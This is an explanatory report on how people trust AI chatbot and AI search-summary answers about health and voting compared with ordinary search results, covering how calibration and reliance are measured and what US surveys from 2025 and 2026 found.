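# Trust in AI-generated health and election information: how people judge chatbots compared with search engines

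## Trust, reliance and two ways of looking things up

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to produce text. People now ask chatbots health and voting questions that they once typed into a search engine. Search engines now also answer such questions in AI-written text above the usual links. This text is called an AI search summary, and Google calls its version AI Overview. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an American nonprofit that works on elections, cites a June 2026 survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. It adds that 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results.

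Researchers ask how much people trust chatbots' answers, whether they trust them more or less than search results, and whether they trust accurate information more than inaccurate information. All three depend on what people see on the screen when they decide whether to believe what they read.

### What happens to a question

Take two ordinary questions: "Can I take ibuprofen with this blood-pressure drug?" and "When is my registration deadline?"

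A traditional search engine looks for matching pages in its index, a stored catalogue of the web, and shows them as a ranked list of links, each with a title, an address and a short extract. Google says it aims to rank pages that people will consider useful and reliable, and that it adds features that lead directly to health organizations and government bodies. For the ibuprofen question, the list might include a national health service page, a commercial health site and a forum thread. The user still has to pick a page, read it and work out whether it applies to the drug they have at home. If two pages disagree, both still appear in the list.

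Even before AI summaries, search pages sometimes offered a single answer. A featured snippet is a passage copied from one web page and shown in a box near the top. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found snippets on 32.5% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, and AI Overviews on 84%. Unlike an AI Overview, a snippet shows one page's own words next to that page's name.

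Google's software generates an AI summary only if it first estimates that one would add something to the ordinary results. It then runs several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. The ibuprofen question might lead to separate searches on the blood-pressure drug, kidney risks and other painkillers. The software retrieves pages from the ordinary search index, and a version of Gemini writes a summary based on them, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The summary appears above the ordinary results and includes links to supporting pages.

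Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The average AI Overview was 283 words long, and those with sources cited an average of 8.5. On a desktop computer, Google at first shows up to three sources beside the summary, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), and a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more". In the test by Agnoli and colleagues, 327 overviews cited no sources. Citations were missing from 17.6% of answers to high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

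The links below the summary are also a poor guide to its sources. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for the same question. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study of trending searches on all subjects, found that 29.8% of the cited websites appeared nowhere on the first page of results. So a user who checks the summary against the links is often reading different evidence, which may be useful as a second opinion but does not show where the summary came from.

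A chatbot without web search retrieves no pages. It generates its whole reply, including any references, from patterns learned in training. ChatGPT normally worked this way until late 2024, when, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Search Feature* (2024) reported, it became able to retrieve current pages and link to them. This limitation matters more for the sample question about a state deadline than for the one about ibuprofen, because a model cannot contain a deadline set after its training, whereas advice on mixing ibuprofen with an established drug changes slowly.

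With web search switched on, a chatbot works more like an AI summary. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT runs a search when a question might benefit from one, rewrites the question as one or more queries, sends these to search companies, and may follow up with narrower queries after the first results. It can add the user's approximate location, inferred from the internet connection, and details stored from earlier conversations. For the registration question, location could supply the state that the user forgot to mention, but it could be the wrong state if, for instance, the user is a student who votes at her parents' address.

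The chatbot's reply then combines information from retrieved pages with what the model learned in training. Links may appear in the text or behind a "Sources" button. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, about four per answer. Readers do not see the other pages or any information in them that contradicts the answer.

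Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe the overall change as a move from navigation, in which people choose among sources, to synthesis, in which they read one answer in one voice. One advantage of synthesis is that a person can give a chatbot the name of a drug, the dose and a history of kidney trouble, and get a reply that takes account of all three. With a list of links, the reader has to do that work. A list doesn't guarantee careful comparison either, since someone who reads only the top extract has in effect read a single answer. But it does show that there are several sources and who they are, whereas a chatbot selects sources and resolves their differences before the reader sees the answer.

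People open a chatbot on purpose, while an AI summary appears on a page they were already using, and Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realise a machine wrote it. This distinction is becoming less clear because Google's search engine now also has an AI Mode, which gives a full AI-written response instead of a short summary.

### How often people meet AI summaries

In the best current figure for health, Agnoli and colleagues found that Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of their questions on 16–18 September 2026. Those questions were long, though, with a median of 31 words, and came from a collection of realistic conversations with chatbots. Summaries are much less common for short searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 26.6% for health, 9.6% for law and government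 and 7.5% for politics.

Much of the difference between these figures comes from how the searches were worded. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and three-quarters were three words or fewer. When Xu and colleagues looked only at searches phrased as questions, the rate rose to 64.7%. It was 72.6% for questions beginning with "when" and 34 out of 35 for those beginning with "can". Both sample questions take one of these forms.

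| Searches | Date | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Full health questions (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | 96.4% |
| Trending US searches, questions only (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Trending US health searches (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 26.6% |
| All trending US searches (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Estimates from commercial trackers fall in between. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported that AI Overviews appeared on about 43% of all Google queries in July by Similarweb's estimate, and 48% by Semrush's. Baidu, the Chinese search engine, also shows AI summaries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found them on 82.0% of Chinese-language test queries there, and on 97.7% of those about health.

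Counts of how often Google shows AI answers go out of date quickly. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found AI answers on 51% of health queries and 1% of Covid queries, using searches run in October and November 2024 in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews. When Aral and colleagues repeated the same queries in autumn 2025 across 243 countries, AI answers appeared on 66% of Covid queries and 58% of other health queries. For US searches on all topics, the rate rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were the same, the increase must have come from changes at Google. Aral and colleagues connect the Covid jump to the change of US administration in January 2025. The timing fits, but a count of search results cannot establish Google's reasons.

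Google's handling of voting questions has been less stable. In February 2026, it began replacing written summaries with plain links on many election searches. By September, it was announcing that official polling places and registration deadlines would appear in Search, including AI Overviews, and in the Gemini chatbot (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Voters who asked the same question in different months of 2026 may have seen quite different pages.

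### Trust and reliance

Research on trust in machines usually starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed studies of autopilots, factory controllers and similar equipment to explain two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

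Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Studies of search results and chatbots mostly use "trust" more narrowly, to mean a person's belief that an answer or its source is accurate and dependable. Li and Aral, for example, asked participants whether a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. In this setting, reliance means acting on the answer.

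Either trust or reliance can occur without the other. A voter may fully believe the deadline a chatbot gave her and still phone the county office to check, because the call takes two minutes. A patient may doubt an answer about ibuprofen and follow it anyway, because the pharmacy is closed and his back hurts. A survey that asks people how much they trust chatbots therefore does not measure how many act on what chatbots tell them.

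Trust should be judged by how well it matches the system's real performance, not by how high it is. Lee and See call this match calibration. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. When applied to answers, resolution is called discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

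Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 voting questions correctly. A user who correctly expects nine in ten answers to be right but accepts all 100 still acts on ten wrong ones, because she trusts them as much as the right ones. A user who rejects all 100 avoids those errors but loses 90 correct answers. Fully calibrated trust matches how often the answers are right and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

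### Trust in a source and trust in an answer

The first user in that example trusts the source about as much as she should but misjudges how far to trust individual answers. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks specificity, because it applies to the whole system when it should vary with the task and the moment. They cite research on trust between people that found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a particular person. If the same holds for machines, a person's opinion of "AI" or ChatGPT will only loosely predict how she judges a single reply.

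The two judgements also have different grounds. Lee and See list three bases for trust in a system: its past performance, people's understanding of how it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. All three concern the source. A user might have had good results from a chatbot for a year, know that it searches the web, and think well of the company, but still not know whether a date it gives her is correct. She needs knowledge of the subject, a clue in the answer itself, or another source to judge that.

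The source of an AI summary could be Google, the Gemini model or the linked websites, and it is not obvious which. Li and Aral note that earlier research on web pages measured trust in the message, the source, the sponsor and the site. Traditional search keeps these fairly distinct, since the health service's page carries the health service's name. An AI summary combines them under Google's name. People who have found Google's links dependable for twenty years may extend that trust to text produced by a different process, but a survey question about "trust in search results" would not detect this.

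### Why health and voting go together

Google puts health and election information in the same category. It tells its search quality raters to apply the strictest scrutiny to pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where misinformation could seriously harm individuals or society. Health has its own heading among these topics, and Search Engine Journal reported that a revision added "election and voting information" to the civic heading.

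In both health and elections, the right answer depends on details that the question often leaves out, so a fluent general answer can be right for most people but wrong for the person asking. Whether ibuprofen is safe depends on which blood-pressure drug the person takes, how well their kidneys work, and how much ibuprofen they take and for how long. American voting rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and they change from one election to the next. States United points out that an answer for the wrong state or year can make a voter miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place.

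People with health or election questions can also consult better sources than a chatbot. A pharmacist or doctor can look at the patient's record. The election office that publishes a registration deadline also enforces it, so a change appears there first. Trusting a chatbot sensibly therefore depends partly on knowing when to ask these sources instead.

The differences between health and election information matter just as much for reading the evidence. Medical errors can often be corrected. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient has been taking the wrong painkiller can stop it at the next visit. But someone who misses a registration deadline cannot vote in that election, at least in states that do not let people register on polling day. Some health errors are also irreversible, and Agnoli and colleagues place questions about emergencies in their highest risk class because missing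 an emergency can delay urgent care.

Errors in voting answers are also much easier to identify. Anyone can check a registration deadline against the state's website, but health answers rarely reduce to one fact. Agnoli and colleagues used physicians' marking schemes with a median of 12 criteria per question, covering both what a good answer should include and what it should avoid. When physicians judged whether answers met such criteria, they scored only 0.68 for agreement with one another, where 1 is perfect, so whether a reader was right to trust a health answer can depend on which doctor marked it.

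## How calibrated trust is measured

Researchers assess whether trust is calibrated by comparing how much people trust a set of answers with how many of those answers are correct. They measure trust by asking people about a source, asking them to rate a single answer, or observing what they do with that answer. With each method, someone must also check whether the answers are correct.

### Questions about a source

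Pollsters typically ask people how much they trust health information from AI chatbots, and offer choices such as "a lot", "some" and "not at all". These questions are cheap to ask, and pollsters can repeat them every year to find a trend.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an AI system helped people spot fake hotel reviews. Participants rated four statements about theAI from 1 to 7. One was "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and another concerned whether the AI would keep their best interests in mind. A person could believe that it would and still expect it to make plenty of mistakes. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies and finds that many trust scales contain separate questions on a system's performance, workings and purpose,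 but that few researchers analyse these separately.

The main weakness of all these questions is that their answers don't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. One person who trusts chatbots "some" may expect nine answers in ten to be right, and another may expect five. Respondents may also be thinking of recipes when the researcher has drug interactions in mind.

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system do not predict very well how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

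Researchers could measure calibrated trust better by asking people how many out of 100 answers about voting rules a chatbot would get right. They could then compare each person's estimate with the chatbot's score on a graded test.

### Ratings of a single answer

Readers use credibility scales to rate the text in front of them. Li and Aral asked participants how much they agreed that a text was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They reversed the "biased" rating, so that a 2 became a 6, and averaged the five ratings. Someone who answered 6, 6, 2, 4 and 6 would score 5.6.

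The five ratings mostly moved together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.87 for every topic. The bias question fitted least well. Its link to the attitude that the five questions share was between 0.42 and 0.56, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for accuracy. Averaging the ratings therefore partly hides what readers thought about slant, which matters for political topics because an answer can be accurate but slanted.

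Consistency between the ratings doesn't show that the answer deserved them, and a score of 5.6 can't be converted into a percentage chance of being right. Researchers can learn much more from such scales if they include answers they know to be wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did this with chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a tiny difference given that the standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings around the average, was about 0.9. Without this comparison, the researchers would have known only that people thought the answers fairly accurate.

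Asking people to rate a response's accuracy may also change how they judge it, because the question gives them a reason to read it more carefully than a patient looking for a quick answer at home would.

### Accepting, switching and checking

Behaviour comes closer to what matters in the end, which is whether people act on wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and described two common counts. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the advice. The switch fraction is how often they change their minds after seeing it, for which Campagner and colleagues (2026) give this formula:

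Switch fraction = switches from disagreement to agreement / all initial disagreements

For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a patient thinks a side effect has a 10% chance of happening, a chatbot says 30%, and she settles on 25%, she has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A person who adopts every answer has a switch fraction of 100% whether the chatbot is excellent or terrible.

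Behaviour also has causes other than trust. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may hand a task to a machine simply to save themselves work. People may also check information they don't doubt, as when a voter phones the county office about a deadline she already believes. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who trusted the AI answers more also clicked on them more, although they spent less time on them, so a researcher who took clicks as a sign of doubt would have mistaken higher trust for lower trust.

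Acceptance rates are more informative when researchers calculate them separately for right and wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested health chatbots with ASHAs, community health workers in India. On clear-cut questions, the workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. The researchers call this difference of 26.0 percentage points "calibrated trust", although it measures discrimination, meaning how well the workers told correct answers from incorrect ones. With one version of the chatbot, the workers followed 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of incorrect ones, a difference of 81.4 points.

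### Appropriate reliance

Another problem with acceptance rates is that people often accept an answer because they already believed it. If a voter knows her registration deadline and the chatbot gives the same date, her agreement doesn't measure how well she judges chatbots.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for two decisions. Participants answer on their own, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The researchers discard the cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, and calculate two rates from the rest:

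Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

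In the hotel-review experiment, participants scored 71.9% for relative self-reliance but 29.6% for relative AI reliance, so they missed most of their chances to learn from the system. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, with no significant change in relative self-reliance. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so researchers using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

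These rates can also reveal harm that an overall improvement hides. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians skin-disease questions and then showed them a language model's answers with sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about a third of the time.

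Leaving out the cases of initial agreement means that some harmful errors are missed. Suppose a patient wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure drug, and a chatbot tells her that it is. Neither rate counts this, although the chatbot has confirmed a dangerous mistake. Raees and Papangelis note that the older practice of counting every accepted wrong answer does treat this case as overreliance.

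The exclusions also leave few cases to analyse. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions, but the physician was initially right and the model wrong in only 48. Their estimate of relative self-reliance is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%.

The two-step procedure is somewhat artificial as well. People often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, and committing to an answer first might make them more critical of the advice or less willing to change their minds. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a similar multi-step procedure.

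A high score on both rates may also not be the right goal for everyone. Schemmer and colleagues discuss a case from earlier automation research in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. Always following the machine would give better results than deciding alone, but the person's relative self-reliance would be zero. They reply that people can do better still if some of the machine's errors follow a pattern they can learn to recognise. Errors without a pattern lower the score however sensible the person is. A patient with no medical training may face many errors she cannot spot.

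### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The most direct test of calibration is to ask people, for each answer, how likely it is to be right, and then mark the answers. The simplest result is the average gap:

Average gap = mean stated confidence − share of answers that are right

A positive gap means people trust the answers too much overall, and a negative one means they trust them too little. But opposite mistakes can cancel out. For example, a chatbot might get 38 of 50 health answers right (76%) and 48 of 50 voting answers right (96%). A user who expects 96% on health and 76% on voting would have an average confidence of 86%, which equals the chatbot's overall accuracy. Her gap would be zero, although she trusts the health answers 20 points too much and the voting answers 20 points too little.

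Expected calibration error catches this. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the confidence people gave them, find how far confidence was from accuracy in each group, and average the results, with larger groups counting for more:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right in group − mean confidence in group|

The confused user scores 0.20, and perfect calibration scores 0. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so researchers need to report the average gap as well to show whether people trusted too much or too little. The formula also needs a lot of data. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calculated the score for whole groups because each participant had rated only 40 answers, but a group can look well calibrated when half its members trust too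 much and half too little.

Discrimination needs a different calculation. Researchers take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and see which got more confidence:

Discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Statisticians use the area under the curve to measure how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pairs in which a right and a wrong answer got equal confidence have to count as half. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues counts only pairs in which the right answer got more confidence, so it would give 0 to someone who felt equally sure of every answer.

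Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can also calculate it from ratings on a 1-to-7 scale or from whether people accept or reject each answer. The community health workers' 26-point difference between right and wrong answers gives a discrimination of 0.63.

### Two users and 100 answers

Two people with good average trust can still score differently. In an invented example, a chatbot gives both people the same 100 answers, 86 of which are right.

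User A has a good sense of how accurate the chatbot is overall and gives every answer 86% confidence. User B gives 95% confidence to 84 answers, of which 80 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 16, of which 6 are right.

User B's mean confidence is (84 × 95% + 16 × 40%) / 100, or 86.2%, so her average gap is 0.2 points. In her high-confidence group, 95.2% of answers are right, 0.2 points above her estimate. In her low-confidence group, 37.5% are right, 2.5 points below her estimate. Weighting these differences by group size gives a calibration error of about 0.006.

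Her discrimination is measured by pairing each of the 86 right answers with each of the 14 wrong ones, which makes 1,204 pairs. The right answer got more confidence in 80 × 10 = 800 of them. Another 380 are ties, which count as half each and add 190. The total is 990 out of 1,204, or about 0.82.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.006 |
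| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Errors flagged by low confidence | 0 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

User A scores perfectly on the two calibration measures and User B scores very slightly worse, but User B can better tell which answers are likely to be wrong. If she checks the 16 answers she doubts, she finds ten of the 14 errors. User A has no reason to check one answer before another, so he would find about two errors on average in 16 checks and would need about 71 checks to find ten.

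*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study that showed real users a system's confidence scores. The scores calibrated users' trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

User B's score of 0.82 would be impressive. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' own confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues found that people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6.

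Good discrimination alone isn't enough either. If User B gave 20% to the answers she now gives 95%, and 10% to the rest, her discrimination would still be 0.82, but she would expect most of the chatbot's answers to be wrong and might reject 80 correct ones.

### What a poll can't show

Suppose a poll finds that only 30% of adults trust chatbots' health answers. The 30% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many answers they expect to be right or whether their caution is warranted. If the chatbots are right 86% of the time and the people who distrust them expect half the answers to be wrong, those people are badly calibrated and will probably ignore good advice.

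Even a poll that asked for percentages could mislead. If half the public expected every answer to be right and the other half expected 72% to be right, the average would be the correct 86%, though nobody would have given that figure. A poll also can't measure discrimination, because it doesn't show people right and wrong answers to tell apart. People with little trust in chatbots overall may still believe the particular answers that are wrong. Because chatbots keep changing, the same level of trust could also be too high for one year's models and too low for the next year's.

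Raees and Papangelis observe that research on AI advice has mostly measured trust rather than whether people rely on the right answers. One reason is that someone has to check every answer for accuracy, and for health questions that means paying physicians, who don't always agree.

Errors can also be too rare to study. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a participant who reads 20 answers will see one mistake on average, so researchers include more errors than the system would normally make. The AI system in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. This gives participants enough errors to detect but distorts the average gap, because someone who reasonably expects the system to be accurate will look overconfident when half its advice is wrong.

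Some researchers have studied how to change people's trust in a system without checking whether that trust is warranted. Wischnewski and colleagues included only studies that compared trust with what the system could do, and just two of their 96 papers were about medicine. They excluded various other health papers that tried to raise trust regardless of how well the system worked. They suggest those papers may have had this aim because people tend to trust medical automation too little. Their search ended in November 2022, so it is weak evidence about research on today's chatbots. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about chatbots' health information, also relies on levels of trust. The warnings lowered trust and narrowed the gap in trust between the people who understood AI least and those who understood it best. The study describes this as correcting miscalibrated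 trust, which is fair only if the better-informed group had the right level of trust to begin with.

Other studies hold accuracy constant. Li and Aral showed the same text to some people as an AI answer and to others as an ordinary search result, so any difference in trust had to come from the presentation. An experiment like this can show that trust changed while accuracy stayed the same, but not which group trusted the text by the right amount.

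## What surveys find about trust in health and election answers

Most Americans who have used AI for health questions say they trust it at least a fair amount, and most who haven't used it do not. Very few Americans put much trust in what chatbots tell them about government and elections. These findings come from U.S. polls taken in 2025 and 2026. The results vary widely, largely because pollsters asked different groups different questions.

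### How many people use AI for health questions

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the past year, 32% had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from an AI tool or chatbot, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Google now shows an AI summary for most full health questions, so many of the 68% had probably read AI-written advice without counting themselves as AI users.

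In the same week, the Harris Poll asked 2,057 adults about AI and medical information for Merck Manuals, a medical reference publisher. *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports that about twice as many people said they used AI for this purpose as in KFF's poll. Part of the difference may come from the samples. The Harris Poll surveyed people only online, whereas KFF also interviewed some by telephone and adjusted its results to match how often Americans use the internet. KFF also asked only about the past year. Narrower questions produce much lower figures. When YouGov, a polling company, asked where people turn first for health information, only 8% chose AI tools.

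Two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked different questions about using chatbots for health, so comparing their results can suggest a false trend. In October 2025, Pew surveyed 5,111 adults, and 22% said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes (Pew Research Center, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 2026). In June 2026, it surveyed 3,488 adults, and 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

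The two questions are too different to show whether use rose or fell over the eight months. Use seems to have risen by half if the October figure leaves out the 18% of respondents who said they got health information from chatbots "rarely". Including them brings the October share to about 40%, and use would then have fallen.

A question that KFF has repeated gives better evidence of growth. In May 2026, 29% of 2,480 adults said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). This figure is somewhat hard to reconcile with the earlier poll. If only 32% had used AI for health at all in the past year, nearly every user would have to be a monthly one. People probably estimate their own habits loosely, and they may answer differently when asked how often they do something than when asked whether they did it.

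### How far people trust the health answers

In KFF's poll of February and March, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. For mental health, the figures were 62% of users and 16% of non-users. People who had used AI for physical health advice made up 29% of adults, so the trust figure for all adults works out at about 33%.

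Pew Research Center found that 18% of adults who ever get health information from chatbots rated it as extremely or very accurate. Pew didn't ask the 59% of adults who never use chatbots for health information to rate it. Ratings of other sources also came only from the people who used them. Of each source's users, 65% rated health care providers as highly accurate, 48% said this of major health websites such as WebMD, and 7% said it of social media.

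Pew's 18% and KFF's 69% differ partly because the two surveys treated middle answers differently. KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, but Pew's 18% leaves out chatbot users who chose "somewhat accurate". Most users chose that answer, and only 23% chose "not too" or "not at all" accurate. Including "somewhat accurate" would raise Pew's figure to about three-quarters.

In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI search summaries rather than chatbots. Of the people who had seen them when looking up health questions, 63% found them at least somewhat reliable, including 8% who found them very reliable. Medical Economics' *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says* (2025) based its headline on the 63%, but a headline based on the 8% would have given the opposite impression. Unlike chatbot users, many of these people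 never chose to consult AI. That may be why the 63% is lower than the three-quarters for chatbots, although the two polls were worded differently and took place six months apart.

Pollsters also get lower figures for trust when they offer a neutral answer. West Health, a nonprofit that works on health care costs, and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). About a quarter had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, reported that about a third of these users trusted the accuracy of AI health information and advice, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither.

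Some people who would have told KFF that they trusted AI "a fair amount" probably gave Gallup the neutral answer. If everyone who chose the neutral answer had instead said they trusted AI, Gallup's figure would have been about 66%, close to KFF's 69%. Some would surely have said they distrusted it, so the neutral option is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Gallup also asked about "accuracy" and included advice, while KFF asked about "reliable information".

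People are more positive when pollsters ask whether AI is helpful. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% gave a lower rating. Someone who asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug may find the reply helpful because it explains what the drug does and suggests questions for the pharmacist, even if she doesn't know whether it is correct about the interaction. KFF's poll similarly found that 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

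Opinions are much less favourable when the question is about medical care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of all adults in Pew's June survey were uncomfortable with AI being used for health care tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Yet 25% of adults in the same survey had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms. People may distinguish between looking up a possible cause at home and having a clinic use AI to decide on their treatment.

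Researchers can avoid some of these wording problems by asking people to compare AI with a source they know. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,096 adults in October 2025. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reported that 6% trusted AI health information more than their own health care provider and another 15% trusted it equally. Nearly half trusted it at least as much as what they saw on social media. These answers are easier to interpret than "somewhat", although they still depend on what each person thinks of their doctor.

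| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, April 2025 (Medical Economics) | People who had seen AI answers in search | At least somewhat reliable | 63% |
| NORC, October 2025 (Burke-Garcia) | All adults | Trust AI at least as much as their own provider | 21% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | People who ever get health information from chatbots | Extremely or very accurate | 18% |
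| West Health-Gallup, late 2025 (Swenson and Sanders) | Users in the past 30 days | Strongly or somewhat trust its accuracy | About a third |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Users for physical health in the past year | Trust it a great deal or a fair amount | 69% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | People who had not used it for physical health | Trust it a great deal or a fair amount | 18% |
| Pew, June 2026 (Kikuchi and colleagues) | Users for any of eight health purposes | Extremely or very helpful | 47% |

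### Trust in answers about government and elections

A polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) and asked how much they trusted 15 sources for information about the government. Chatbots came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, 22% a moderate amount, and 71% only a little or not at all.

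The centre told people to answer regardless of how often they used each source. Most therefore had little experience of using chatbots this way, since 51% never got information about the government from one and another 27% did so less than once a week. KFF's health figures suggest that regular users would have trusted chatbots more.

Trust in the alternatives was also low. Public television and radio did best, with 27% of people trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Federal agencies, often the original source of the information, got 11%, which is hard to distinguish from the chatbots' 7% given the margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. But far more people put little or no trust in chatbots (71%) than in federal agencies (54%).

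AI did better when AP-NORC asked how often various sources were based on facts. For chatbots, 16% of adults said always or often, 43% sometimes, and 41% rarely or never. For "artificial intelligence-assisted internet search engines (such as Google AI Overviews)", 16% also said always or often, but 36% said rarely or never. The figures for media reporting were 18% and 34%, so the public considered AI-assisted search about as factual as the news.

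This is the closest any of these polls comes to comparing trust in chatbots with trust in search engines, but it compares two kinds of AI-written answer. None of the polls asked people to rate an ordinary list of links, though responses about "AI-assisted search" may partly reflect trust in Google's ordinary links.

AP-NORC also asked adults how much they trusted various sources to report the outcome of the November midterms accurately. Some 15% trusted AI-powered search results a great deal or quite a bit, about the same as social media (13%) and well below government certifications of the results (34%).

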